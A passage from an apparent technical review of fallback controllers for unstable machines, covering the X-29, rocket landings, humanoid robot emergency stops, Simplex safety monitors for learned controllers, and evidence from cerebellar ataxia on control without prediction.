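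Stein also shows that feedback on such an aircraft must make some errors worse. Let S be the ratio of the error with feedback to the error without it, which depends on how fast the disturbance oscillates. A theorem by Hendrik Bode fixes the total of ln|S| over all frequencies ω:

∫ ln|S| dω = πp

where p is the rate of the unstable growth. For a stable machine the total is zero, so reducing errors at some frequencies increases them at others. Instability adds to the increase. If the hardware responds reliably only up to a frequency Ωₐ, and the designer wants good control up to Ω₁, the worst amplification is at least

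exp((πp + Ω₁)/Ωₐ)

With Stein's values of p = 6, Ω₁ = 3 and Ωₐ = 40, some errors grow by a factor of 1.7. Several design teams failed to meet the usual military margins, and the X-29 flew under relaxed margins. *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (Grauer, 2025) confirmed the value of Ωₐ but attributed it to the actuators and the control law, whereas Stein had attributed it to the airframe and computers. Since Ωₐ depends partly on the control law, Grauer considers the formula useful for insight but too imprecise for design.

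The X-29 aircraft had a kind of feedback floor. Three analog channels, with much simpler control laws, backed up its three digital channels. It had no learned component, but it shows what a simple controller can achieve on a very unstable aircraft. The table gives figures for both sets of control laws at Mach 0.9 and 8,000 feet, calculated from Grauer's linear models.

| | Digital controller | Analog backup |
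|---|---|---|
| Loss of control strength that causes instability | 54% | 39% |
| Gain in control strength that causes instability | 78% | 109% |
| Extra delay tolerated | 43 ms | 57 ms |
| Highest frequency with good control | 12.6 rad/s | 6.5 rad/s |

With the backup running, the aircraft responded well over only about half the frequency range that it did with the digital controller. The backup tolerated more delay than the digital controller but less loss of control strength, so damage to a control surface would have been more dangerous while the backup was running. As in the table of gains above, feedback on an unstable machine must be neither too strong nor too weak.

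The Airbus A320 also depends on electronic controls, but its airframe is stable. According to Stein, the aircraft can keep cruising if those controls fail, and a mechanical trim system can help land it. A complete failure just before an automatic touchdown could still be catastrophic.

### Rockets in powered descent

Suppose a rocket landing on its engine is descending at 100 metres per second, and the engine can slow it by 10 m/s each second after allowing for gravity. It needs 500 metres to stop. If its controller waits until 500 metres to start braking and the engine then cuts out for one second, the rocket falls another 105 metres and speeds up to 110 m/s. Even at full thrust from then on, it hits the ground at about 64 m/s. To survive the same interruption, it would have had to start braking at 708 metres.

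This resembles the braking car, except that the rocket speeds up if the controller does nothing. Starting early also has a drawback. If the engine's lowest thrust exceeds the rocket's weight, the rocket cannot hover, so a fallback cannot hold it in place while the software restarts.

### Robots that fall when power is cut

Industrial safety practice relies heavily on cutting the power. An emergency stop opens electrical contacts, and the machine coasts or brakes to a standstill. But a walking robot falls without power, so the emergency stop becomes a hazard. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the fail-passive gap. The robot's safe state is balanced standing, which requires working software, sensors and motors.

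Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a work cell around a Unitree G1 humanoid, using certified components to detect a person and send a stop command. In a conventional reference system, the contacts that cut power have a calculated rate of about 1.5 dangerous failures per billion hours. In the humanoid cell, the robot's balancing software replaces those contacts, and nobody has established a failure rate for it.

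Stopping harder can also make a fall more likely. A robot with both feet on the ground can stop quickly, but one mid-step usually has to finish the step first. Ding and colleagues put the worst-case time from detection to standstill at about 1.1 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 m/s, the speed the safety standard assumes, covers about 1.8 metres in that time, and the robot may be walking toward them.

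The team also broke the communication link to the robot in four ways, three times each. In all 12 trials the robot came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds. With only 12 trials, the true failure rate could still be about 20%. The balancing software kept running throughout, so the trials tested the loss of instructions but not the loss of the balance controller.

In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated the recoverable region for the same model of robot. They recorded the robot's states during a task, triggered the stopping controller from each state in a simulator, and noted whether the robot reached a stable stance without falling or hitting anything. They trained a neural network on the results to predict whether a stop would succeed. On five new runs of the physical robot, the network correctly identified 94.1% of the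 states from which stopping was unsafe and 70.0% of the safe ones. In simulation, raising the floor's friction reduced the network's accuracy on unsafe states from 88.8% to 74.7%, because the abrupt stop tipped the robot over its own feet.

A stricter threshold caught 99.4% of unsafe states in simulation but rejected 38% of safe ones. Sun and colleagues argue that accuracy above 99% satisfies an industrial reliability grade called SIL 2. That claim seems too strong, since the figure comes from simulated states in a single task. Ding and colleagues, who include three of the same authors, say more cautiously that a monitor learned from data does not by itself support certification. The stopping controller is also a trained policy, so this design has no feedback floor that is independent of learning.

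A robot can shorten its fall by getting to its knees first, but doing so still takes a controlled movement. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You*, describes a humanoid from Agility Robotics that drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is still drafting standards for these machines. ISO 25785-1 is on industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", which it defines as needing active control to stay balanced. The draft covers legged and wheeled robots in workplaces with restricted or no public access, and it reached committee consultation in 2026. A second part, on integrating such robots into a workplace, is to follow. Meanwhile, Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) cites a projection that manufacturers will ship more than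 50,000 humanoids in 2026.

### A fallback can contain a model

An unstable machine with a long delay can still have a feedback floor, because a fallback can predict without a learned predictor. The method of Kunisch and Rodrigues needs the growth rate, the delay and a record of recent commands, and engineers can measure the first two in advance and keep them fixed. With a = 4 and τ = 0.3, no proportional gain can stabilise the machine without prediction, but feedback can control it near its target if this method replaces the learned predictor.

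The X-29's analog backup already used a lead network to predict, in a simple way, where a signal was going. This circuit responds to how fast the signal is changing as well as to its size. Grauer's figures imply that, at Mach 0.7, it raised the extra delay the backup's loop could tolerate from 58 to 75 milliseconds. Wafi reverses the usual roles by training a neural network controller on a plant without delay and using a fixed Smith predictor to handle the delay when the network goes into use.

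A fixed model has to be accurate enough for the fallback's gain, even after damage, and the designer has to test the model and gain together. Some machines use a learned predictor because nobody has a usable physical model, so this option may not exist for them. A fixed model is also harder to apply to an end-to-end network, which turns camera images directly into motor commands and has no separate predictor to replace.

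## Experiments that break or remove the learned part

A fallback built on a fixed model is only as safe as the model, and engineers can test it by deliberately breaking the main controller. Jäger and colleagues did this with their delivery robot, which has to stay within 1 metre of its path. They reversed the main controller's steering so that it turned away from the path, and relied on a monitor to switch to the fallback. The monitor predicted one control cycle (0.05 seconds) ahead. In 4,000 simulated runs using the same equations as the safety proof, the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from its path. The physical robot, with the same setting, exceeded the 1-metre limit in 27 of 48 interventions and once ended up 11.4 metres from its path.

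The equations assume the robot moves exactly as commanded, with no wheel slip, motor lag or limits on acceleration. Predicting further ahead compensates for this by making the monitor switch earlier. The table adds up the results on the physical robot for circles of three sizes, with a slow fallback, a fast one, or both.

| Cycles predicted ahead | Interventions | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
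|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 5 | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 10 | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 15 | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

Fifteen cycles was enough for this fault, but that number came from the tests, not from the proof.

In the idealised simulation, having two fallbacks gave the main controller 3 to 5 centimetres more room on average, as intended. On the physical robot, all three violations at ten cycles happened when both fallbacks were available and the monitor switched directly to the fast one. That was 3 violations in 43 interventions, compared with none in 86 with a single fallback. With so few violations, chance may explain part of the difference, but a second fallback adds another handover that can go wrong.

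In all but the last three runs, the main controller was a copy of the fallback with its steering reversed, rather than a learned controller. The last three runs used a neural network trained to imitate a human driver, on an urban track and without an injected fault. The monitor intervened about once per run, for roughly a second at most, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path.

### Simulations in which the model is correct

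In the Neural Simplex simulations by Phan and colleagues, the monitor appears to predict with the same model that the simulator runs. If so, the proof rules out collisions in advance, and the runs mainly measure how often the fallback has to act and how much performance is lost when it does.

The first machine was a rover that drives to a target among 12 round obstacles. Its fallback brakes to a stop, turns to a random safe heading and drives on until the network can safely resume. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs from random starting points. In those runs, it was in control for about 16 seconds on average, roughly as long as a whole trip usually takes.

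The network kept learning while the fallback drove. On 1,000 test starts without a fallback, the original network proposed an unrecoverable action in 100 runs and reached the target in 865. After about 71,000 updates, it proposed an unrecoverable action in 8 runs and reached the target in 970. The number of runs that timed out rose from 35 to 50 before falling to 22. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout training and testing, so these results are weak evidence of how the network would perform in unfamiliar surroundings.

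The second machine was an artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for people with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin can push blood sugar dangerously low, and the controller cannot take insulin back, so the fallback switches the pump off. Phan and colleagues deliberately under-trained the network, which triggered the fallback in 250 of the first 400 runs and, after retraining, in none of the remaining 9,600. In a separate test without the fallback, the original network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 runs and the retrained one in none. The retrained network's average total reward was 2.9 times as high, mostly because its runs no longer ended early, while its reward per step rose by only about a quarter.

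This floor protects the patient only from low blood sugar. A state counts as recoverable if blood sugar will not fall below 4 millimoles per litre with the pump off. The fallback does not stop blood sugar from rising, and a person with type 1 diabetes cannot go without insulin for long. If the network failed permanently, the patient would need another source of insulin.

Mehmood and colleagues made both the main planner and the fallback planner unreliable by cutting short the optimisation each one runs. In their first simulation, robots on a circle had to swap places with those opposite. With seven robots, the fallback planner at one point proposed a plan in which two paths crossed. The monitor rejected it and followed the last plan that had passed its check, which kept the robots apart. The team did not return control to the main planner in this run, but the main planner could take over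 again in a harder test with 12 robots. In that test, the monitor used stored plans ten times and every robot reached its target. The smallest distance between robots was 1.724 units, and the minimum allowed was 1.7.

The second simulation had groups of F-16 aircraft flying toward the centre of a circle at about 245 metres per second. The main controller simply sent each aircraft to the opposite side. The fallback took its turning advice from neural networks that were compressed versions of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. That system was designed mainly for two aircraft at a time, so using the networks for larger groups went beyond their intended use.

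With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass 175 feet apart, inside the 500 feet that counts as a near collision. When the monitor checked the plans against a limit of 1,500 feet, the smallest separation was 1,602 feet. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, but with the monitor every pair stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart. The aircraft circled the centre as if on a roundabout, although nobody had programmed them to.

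Checking also reduced needless detours. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but kept the aircraft 5,342 feet apart. With checking, the aircraft passed 1,600 feet apart and stayed closer to their direct routes.

Each of these results comes from a single, symmetrical scenario with an exact model. The simulation may also be too slow for larger groups. On the team's laptop, it ran 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so one processor simulating 15 aircraft in turn could look only about seven seconds ahead in the two seconds between decisions. The check requires the aircraft to turn away from each other and then fly apart for several seconds, and seven seconds is probably too short for both. The aircraft would then safely follow their stored plan, which is initially to fly in circles forever.

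### A pushed pendulum and a speeding rover

Nesti and colleagues ran their tests on physical machines, including a Furuta pendulum, a pole that balances on the end of a rotating arm. A small neural network held the pole upright until a strong push drove it toward instability. The monitor switched to a linear feedback controller, which steadied the pole, and then returned control to the network.

The monitor checked only whether the current state was recoverable, although the team notes that a stability guarantee requires predicting the next state. They left out the prediction because their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious and computing time was short. The slowest of 10,000 control loops took 3.976 of the 4 milliseconds available. The team reports that the omission never caused a problem.

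The other machine was a rover in a 20-metre course of corridors. Its fallback used lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, to limit the rover's speed near walls and obstacles and stop it if it came too close. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the rover triggered a stop within its 100-millisecond sensing cycle. In a simulated cyber-attack, the team doubled the network's speed commands. The rover weaved between the walls, but the fallback slowed it in the bends and it reached the end without an emergency stop.

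Nesti and colleagues had kept the safety zones at the rover's sides small because larger ones would have caused false stops in a corridor about two metres wide. They considered this safe because the network could not command more than 1 metre per second. The attack removed that limit by doubling the network's output, so this part of the safety argument no longer held. The rover still got through, for reasons the original argument doesn't cover, but one successful run is weak evidence that it would do so again. The paper gives sample runs of each test but no failure rate.

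### A car that misses an obstacle

A fallback controller cannot avoid an obstacle that nobody has told it about. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on an earlier design called Perception Simplex, which gives the safety layer its own obstacle detector. The detector uses geometry instead of learning. It is certain to find an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least

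kx + b

where k and b depend on the lidar and the software. With k = 0.01 and b = 0.1 metres, for example, an obstacle 36.4 metres away must be at least 46 centimetres tall. This sets a maximum safe speed, since the car has to be able to stop within the distance at which detection is certain.

The tests simulated a missed obstacle. A learned driving system's commands were recorded on an empty road in CARLA, a driving simulator, and replayed with an obstacle present. Each design drove ten times in each of two situations.

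When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the learned system collided in all ten runs. Both safety designs prevented every collision, but neither finished the route because each run ended once the car braked to a stop.

With the obstacle in a neighbouring lane, the learned system could safely drive past and finished all ten runs. Perception Simplex has no lane information, so it often braked for the harmless obstacle and finished only one run. Synergistic Simplex lets the safety layer use the learned system's lane detection, so the car releases the throttle for an obstacle in a neighbouring lane instead of braking hard. It finished seven of ten runs, in 15.1 seconds on average, compared with 10.5 seconds for the learned system alone.

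The safety layer can also send information about the missed obstacle back to the planner, so that the planner can steer around it. The driving system in CARLA could not accept this information, so Bansal and colleagues tested the approach with a different planner and simulator. The car completed 29 of 39 runs. It succeeded when the planner began to change lanes before the car entered the braking zone.

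Safety layers rarely rely on learned components, and standards generally forbid it. Synergistic Simplex has a safety layer that uses a learned lane detector. Bansal and colleagues prove that this design keeps the original guarantee if the lane detector works and is independent of the obstacle detector. They also give a formula for the risk when both detectors fail. A wrong lane boundary could then mislead the safety layer, so that the car merely releases the throttle for an obstacle directly ahead. To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose a lane fault alone causes an accident 20% of the time, a missed obstacle always causes one without a safety layer, and a lane fault misleads the safety layer half the time. If both detectors fail, the risk of an accident is 100% for the learned system alone, 20% for Perception Simplex and 60% for Synergistic Simplex.

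The independence condition is hard to accept for this car. Both detectors are outputs of the same end-to-end network and use the same sensors, so an unfamiliar scene could easily make both fail. Bansal and colleagues define independence by whether one output feeds into the other, which does not rule out a shared cause of failure. Their guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away from the car.

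### Correctors added to a learned policy

Some cerebellum-inspired robots reverse the usual arrangement. The main policy is a large learned model, often frozen after training, and a small learned module adapts its output to the robot's body and surroundings. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery*, whose capped correction came up earlier, is one example. *SaiVLA-0* (2026) freezes a large vision-language model and trains a small "cerebellum" that turns its features into fast actions. Engineers can move the system to a new robot by retraining only the small module, but removing it would leave the large model with no way to command the robot.

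A corrector can improve recovery because it adapts to a fault that the frozen policy never learned about. In the scalar machine, suppose the frozen policy is u = −0.5x and a fault reverses the actuator, so the error grows by half at every step. A corrector that has adapted to the reversal, and can move the machine by up to 1 unit per step, will bring it back from anywhere within 2 units of the target. From further away, even the largest correction leaves an error of 1.5x − 1, which is more than x, so the machine keeps moving away. If the corrector is removed, even small errors grow again, because only the frozen policy remains. As with the capped residual on a vision-language-action model, that remaining policy is also learned, so it doesn't provide a feedback floor.

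In *A Brain-inspired Embodied Intelligence for Fluid and Fast Reflexive Robotics Control* (2026), Guo, Zhang and colleagues give the corrector much more influence. Their system, NeuroVLA, has three layers. A large vision-language model interprets the scene and the instruction, a "cerebellar" network adjusts the resulting plan using joint and force readings, and a "spinal" network, whose artificial neurons communicate in brief pulses, turns the plan into movements. The team trains all the layers together, so the main policy is not frozen.

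The cerebellar layer changes the plan z as follows:

new z = (1 + γ)(gz) + β

It computes γ, β and g from the recent sensor readings. The gate g lies between 0 and 1 and controls how much of the original plan gets through. After a collision, γ can fall to about −1, which cancels the original plan, while β supplies a movement away from the obstacle. The formula puts no fixed cap on β, so a wrong estimate could replace a good plan with a bad one.

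In an ablation on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, Guo and colleagues compared the full system with a version whose spinal network kept no memory of earlier steps and a version with no cerebellar layer. The full system succeeded most often, with the largest gap in long tasks such as putting a bowl on a stove. The paper gives the success rates only as a chart. In a separate comparison, the cerebellar layer reduced jerk (how abruptly the commanded acceleration changes) by 75.6%.

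In the collision test, which is closer to a test of safety, a robot carrying fragile glassware ran into an unexpected obstruction. NeuroVLA recovered in 54.8% of trials, while the other vision-language-action models never recovered. Those models take more than 200 milliseconds to react and typically kept pushing until the arm stalled or something broke. NeuroVLA reads its force sensor about 200 times per second, and Guo and colleagues give its reaction time as under 20 milliseconds in one place and under 50 in another.

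This result is good evidence that a fast layer with force sensing helps, but the robot still failed to recover in 45.2% of trials, so it doesn't demonstrate a floor. The comparison also changed the whole system, so it doesn't isolate the cerebellar layer's contribution. It would also be useful to test an ordinary rule that stops or withdraws the arm when the measured force exceeds a limit. Engineers could analyse such a rule separately from the networks. Guo and colleagues stress that their reflex is not a hard-coded stop, which helps the robot resume its task but makes the reflex harder to verify.

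### From chosen faults to failure rates

The table compares what remained in the main tests and what it cost.

| Machine | What the test removed or corrupted | What remained | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rover among obstacles (simulated) | Control by the network after an unsafe proposal | Braking and a random new heading | About 16 s under the fallback per affected run |
| Artificial pancreas (simulated) | Training, cut short | Pump switched off | No control of high blood sugar |
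| 15 aircraft (simulated) | Unsafe plans from both controllers | Last plan that passed the check | Detours around the centre |
| Furuta pendulum | Balance, by a strong push | Linear feedback | Temporary loss of the network's control |
| Corridor rover | Limit on the network's speed | Speed limits and stops based on lidar | Slower driving in the bends |
| Car, obstacle in its lane (simulated) | Obstacle detection | Lidar detector and braking | No routes finished |
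| Car, obstacle in the next lane (simulated) | Obstacle detection | The same, plus learned lane detection | 3 of 10 routes unfinished; the rest took 44% longer |
| Delivery robot | Correct steering | Two path-following controllers | Earlier switching, to allow for model errors |
| NeuroVLA | Cerebellar layer | Learned policy | Jerkier commands, fewer successes |

These performance losses are measured on different scales, and some depend on how the team set up the test. The car in its own lane finished no routes partly because the test ended whenever it stopped. A real car might wait for help or drive around the obstacle.

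Fault injection is good at exposing a false assumption because one clear counterexample is enough to disprove it. The first few interventions on the delivery robot revealed more about its model than 4,000 simulated runs that shared the model's mistakes. Such simulations can still catch programming errors and show how often the fallback interferes.

Estimating a failure rate is much harder. The rate depends on how often each kind of fault occurs and how often the fallback fails when that fault occurs. These experiments address only the second part, and only for faults that the team chose. The delivery robot had no violations in 70 interventions at 15 cycles, but its true violation rate could still be about 4% per intervention, assuming the interventions were independent. The tests that showed 15 cycles to be enough all used reversed steering on three circles, and a different fault might need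 a longer prediction.

The choice of faults also favoured the fallbacks. None of the Simplex tests disabled a sensor that the fallback needed, or damaged the brakes or motors. Such faults can be common-cause failures, which impair the learned controller and the fallback together. More runs with the same bad commands would reduce uncertainty about how the fallbacks handle those commands, but would not show how they handle these other faults.

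## What cerebellar damage shows about losing a predictor

People with damage to the cerebellum live for years with a worse predictor, whereas the machine tests in the previous section corrupted or removed a component for only seconds or minutes. The cerebellum sits at the back of the brain and contains more than half of its neurons. Signals from the eyes, skin and muscles take tens to hundreds of milliseconds to reach the brain, which is too slow for steering a fast movement by feedback alone. *Contribution of the Cerebellum to Predictive Motor Control* explains that researchers think the brain compensates by using a copy of each command it sends to the muscles to estimate where the limb is now. Several kinds of evidence suggest that the cerebellum makes this estimate.

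Damage to the cerebellum causes ataxia, not paralysis. *Small but Mighty* (Fiez and Stoodley, 2024) describes the result as a loss of well-coordinated, well-timed movement. People with ataxia reach past a target or stop short of it, then make several corrections that swing the hand back and forth. Their muscles and senses usually still work, so their movements give a rough idea of the feedback floor in a living system. The comparison is inexact because a damaged cerebellum may fail actively, by continuing to send wrong predictions, rather than silently.

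### Following a dot with one joint

In *Cerebellar patients have intact feedback control*, Zimmet, Cao and colleagues (2020) asked 11 patients and 11 healthy controls of similar age to follow a moving dot. A robotic frame supported the arm and let only the elbow move. A screen hid the arm, so participants saw only a cursor representing their fingertip. The dot's path combined 15 sine waves, which made it very hard to anticipate.

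The cursor moved 35% further than the hand in some trials and 35% less in others, and nobody told the participants. A person who ignored the cursor would have moved as before. Both groups changed the size of their movements, typically by a little over half of what full compensation required, with no significant difference between them. With 11 people in each group, the test could have missed a modest difference.

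The patients did lag further behind the fast parts of the dot's motion. To explain this, Zimmet and colleagues fitted models in which the hand moves at a speed proportional to the error, like the cart in the section on delay. The models had separate delays for seeing the dot and for sensing the hand. In the four models they preferred, both groups had the same gain, between 2.5 and 2.8 per second. The delay in sensing the hand was 141 to 183 milliseconds for patients and zero for controls.

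Nerve signals take time to travel, so the controls were probably predicting where their hand was. The team concluded that a healthy cerebellum works much like a Smith predictor and that the patients lack one. Two of the four models gave the patients a shorter delay for the hand than for the dot, which could mean that some prediction survived or that signals from the muscles are faster.

By the cart's rule, these patients should be stable without a predictor, because their gain times their delay is between 0.38 and 0.48, well below the limit of 1.57. But a loop with these values would overshoot a stationary target by less than 3%, which is too little to explain the swings seen in patients. The models fit slow, cautious tracking and must leave out something that matters in quick reaches.

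The patients' difficulty also depended on speed. When the dot followed a single, predictable sine wave, the controls tracked it with little lag. The patients kept up at 0.10 and 0.25 cycles per second, where visual feedback is fast enough, but fell behind at higher frequencies. Ten of the 11 controls had a smaller total error than the patient of similar age.

In a third experiment, 12 patients bent the elbow by 30 degrees to reach a target, and the cursor showed

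elbow angle + c × elbow acceleration

with the constant c tuned for each patient. A positive c advances the phase of the feedback. The cursor runs ahead of the hand while the arm speeds up and falls behind it while the arm slows down, which probably encourages a longer reach. This helped patients who tended to stop short. Those who tended to overshoot needed a negative c, which delays the phase. With the right setting, the arm's first stop was closer to the target, which is good evidence that the patients could use visual feedback. Some oscillation around the target remained.

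### Feedforward that arrives late

Zimmet and colleagues measured only how the hand responded to the dot, and a late response could come from either feedback or feedforward. Cao, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback and feedforward control are differentially delayed in cerebellar ataxia*, separated the two. They shipped virtual-reality equipment to the homes of 17 patients and 18 controls, who moved the whole arm to keep a cursor on an unpredictable target. A second unpredictable signal, unrelated to the first, shook the cursor. The cursor's position y was then

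y = Fr + B(r − y) + d

where r is the target's position and d is the shaking. F is the movement a person makes in direct response to the target, and B is the response to the visible error. The shaking affects the hand only through B, so the response to the shaking reveals B. The response to the target then gives F. Feedforward here means working out the command that should take the hand to the target, without forecasting where the target will go next.

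| | Patients | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback delay | 144 ms | 123 ms |
| Feedforward delay | 245 ms | 185 ms |
| Feedback gain | 1.0 | 1.3 |

Cao and colleagues found that a simple gain and delay described the feedforward commands well in both groups. The gains did not differ significantly, but the patients' commands came 60 milliseconds later. The researchers had expected the damage to distort the commands, for instance by leaving some of the arm's dynamics out of the calculation.

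This complicates the first study's account, in which patients have normal feedback but lack a predictor. In the second study, their feedback is about a quarter weaker, and part of what looked like missing prediction may be late feedforward. The models of Zimmet and colleagues also support this, since in them patients respond to the dot 36 to 69 milliseconds later than controls. However, the second study does not rule out a Smith predictor. The controls' 123-millisecond delay is compatible with one, because nobody can predict random shaking, and even a person with a perfect model of their own arm has to see the cursor jump before correcting it.

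The weaker feedback could be another symptom, but it may also help the patients. When Cao and colleagues raised the gain in their simulation of the patients to the controls' value of 1.3, tracking became slightly worse and the stability margin shrank. They suggest that the lower gain compensates for the longer delay, much as lowering the cart's gain keeps it stable after its predictor fails. The simulation shows that a lower gain suits these delays, but it doesn't show that the brain reduced the gain for that reason.

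Stability may not be the main benefit either. If the gain is per second, as for the cart, a gain of 1.3 and a delay of 0.144 seconds multiply to 0.19, far below the stability limit of 1.57. A more likely benefit comes from the trade-off Stein described, in which feedback that reduces slow errors amplifies faster ones. The target and the shaking both had many fast components, so stronger feedback could easily have increased the total error.

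Late feedforward is also a different fault from absent feedforward. Feedforward trailed feedback by 62 milliseconds in the controls and by 101 in the patients, and Cao and colleagues suspect that this mismatch contributes to the patients' poor coordination. A comparable fault in a machine would be a network that forecasts a gust correctly but delivers the forecast late. Setting the predictor's output to zero does not test for this fault.

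The team also displayed the next 500 milliseconds of the target's path to make up for part of the missing time. Both groups tracked better with this preview, but the controls improved more, even though they had less error to remove. The patients could therefore use a forecast provided to them, but less effectively than the controls.

### Blocking the cerebellum's output for a few minutes

Patients have often had years to adapt, so their movements reflect both the damage and any compensation they have learned. Sinha, Israely and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling acute motor deficits and adaptive responses*, separated these effects in four monkeys. They placed an electrode in the main tract that carries signals out of the cerebellum. Stimulating the tract 130 times per second disrupted those signals, and stopping the stimulation restored them.

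The monkeys reached for one of eight targets in blocks of about 80 normal trials, followed by about 50 with the stimulation on. Their success rate fell from 86.5% to 75.3%. Trials had strict time limits, so an accurate but slow reach could count as a failure.

In outward reaches that used both the shoulder and the elbow, the hand's top speed was 4.3% below normal in the first one or two attempts at a target and 8.2% below normal by the 11th to 20th. Sinha and colleagues attribute the first drop to weaker muscle force, because it came too soon to be a strategy. They think the later slowing was an adaptation. When one joint moves, it pushes on the other, and a healthy cerebellum helps predict and cancel that push. Moving more slowly makes the push smaller. In reaches that hardly moved the elbow, speed dropped at once and then stayed level, which fits this explanation.

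Slowing down did not restore coordination. When the team compared reaches of similar speed, the hand's path varied 34.6% more during stimulation. The monkeys also spent more of each reach moving one joint while the other paused, and this did not improve with repetition. In a related experiment on two monkeys, *Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation* found that the animals could still partly adapt to a new force pushing on the arm, although their paths varied more.

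The immediate weakness complicates the comparison with machines. Deleting the forecast from the drone formula leaves the feedback terms unchanged. But the cerebellum also strongly excites the motor cortex, the region that sends many of the commands for voluntary movement, so blocking its output weakens the rest of the controller. The block was also probably only partial, and it interrupted some signals entering the cerebellum, so Sinha and colleagues did not observe the complete removal of a single component.

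### People born without a cerebellum

A few people grow up with almost no cerebellum. *Two Curious Cases of Complete Cerebellar Agenesis* (Leck and Pickett, 2021) describes a 55-year-old accountant who saw a doctor about back pain and a 70-year-old retired mechanic with headaches and worsening balance. Scans showed neither had a cerebellum. Both had worked for a living, but both had fallen repeatedly throughout their lives, and the accountant had broken bones. The mechanic's speech had always been severely slurred.

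An older case led to an argument about how well people with little or no cerebellum can move. A man known as H.C. died in 1939 at the age of 76, and anatomists later found by chance that he lacked nearly all of his cerebellum. In 1994 the neuroscientist Mitchell Glickstein wrote that there was no evidence about H.C.'s abilities, and that stories of his normal movement were a medical myth. Boyd replied in *Cerebellar agenesis revisited* with papers from a family garage. H.C.'s death certificate listed his occupation as manual labourer, and hospital notes from when he was 67 recorded that his speech was slow and slurred but that he could get around unassisted. Boyd accepts that these records don't show how well H.C. moved during his working life.

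The papers show that a person with almost no cerebellum can hold a manual job, but not that such a person moves normally. Fiez and Stoodley call the idea that these people have intact abilities a "neuromyth", because every well-studied case shows some motor impairment.

These brains also developed without a working predictor rather than losing one, and they had decades to find other ways of controlling movement. *Learning to live without the cerebellum* (2015) describes a 48-year-old man whose severe delays in childhood and adolescence, including in movement, improved over the years. His case is evidence about slow compensation, but we can't use it to predict what would happen if a healthy adult's cerebellum suddenly stopped working.

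The published adult cases also leave out anyone who died in childhood. Leck and Pickett found 17 earlier published cases, some in infants. Costanzo, Zanni and colleagues (2022), in *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria*, point out that high mortality leaves few data on living patients. The girl they followed from age 5 to 15 could not walk until she was 3, but she also had malformations elsewhere in her brain. Infants with one rare genetic disorder have neither a cerebellum nor a pancreas, and *Congenital etiologies of exocrine pancreatic insufficiency* gives their life expectancy as less than six months. The missing pancreas is dangerous by itself, so these deaths do not show how lethal the missing cerebellum is. The published cases may also be biased in the other direction, because people with mild symptoms may never have a scan.

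### Walking and falling

Missing a target while reaching in a supportive frame does no harm. Walking is more like controlling the unstable machines discussed earlier. In *Dissociated cerebellar contributions to feedforward gait adaptation*, Bunday, Ellmers and colleagues (2024) asked 12 controls and eight patients with damage to the part of the cerebellum that helps with balance to step onto a moving treadmill, much like an airport walkway. The belt moved 40% faster than each person's usual approach speed.

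Participants could see the belt moving before they reached it. On the first attempt, the controls approached 33% faster than before, while the patients sped up by only 15%, which was not statistically significant. Once on the belt, both groups tensed the shin muscle that helps to stop a backward fall. This reaction was weaker in the patients after the team adjusted for belt speed, so their feedback was also impaired to some extent. Patients who needed help in the first trials had an experimenter on each side to support them.

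In *Multimodal Mobility Assessment Predicts Fall Frequency and Severity in Cerebellar Ataxia*, Schniepp, Huppert and colleagues (2022) recorded patients' falls in daily life for six months, using diaries and monthly phone calls. All the patients could walk without aids at the start, and their ataxia was moderate on average. Even so, 64% fell at least once, compared with 16% of healthy participants. About three quarters of the patients' falls happened indoors, and most were on level ground. Of the patients who fell, 29% had an injury that needed medical attention. Some patients had conditions, such as Friedreich ataxia, that also damage nerves outside the cerebellum, so poor prediction may not explain every fall.

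The human and animal evidence suggests that feedback can keep a body moving when prediction is late or damaged, but the movement is slower and less accurate, and it often oscillates. The patients' fall rates show that a system can keep working this way without being safe. Those rates can't be used to estimate how far a particular machine's performance would drop, because most patients keep part of their cerebellum and the rest of the brain adapts around the damage. The monkeys adapted by slowing down within 20 attempts at a target, and the patients' lower feedback gain may be another adaptation. A fixed fallback controller makes neither change unless its designer builds it in.

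## Service records and accident reports

A fixed fallback has to work in conditions that no experimenter chose. The best record of this is probably that of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes over an F-16 fighter when the pilot is about to fly it into the ground. According to Air Force figures cited in Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology*, crashes of this kind, in which nothing is wrong with the aircraft, account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The pilot may have fainted under high g-forces, lost track of which way is up, or concentrated too hard on a target.

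### A recovery at the last moment

Auto GCAS works like a Simplex monitor, with the pilot in place of the learned controller. The software uses the aircraft's position, its known performance and a stored terrain map to continuously predict the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery started now. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the recovery begins as soon as the predicted path touches the terrain profile. The autopilot then rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until it is clear of the ground.

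A jet in a 30-degree dive at 250 metres per second loses 125 metres of height every second. If it needs one second to roll upright, it loses 125 metres during the roll and about 210 more during a 5-g pull. It must therefore start recovering by about 335 metres above the ground, and a one-second delay would be fatal. (These are round numbers for illustration, not the system's settings.) Starting earlier would add a safety margin, but fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and a system that kept interrupting them would probably soon be switched off. The pilot can also override this system.

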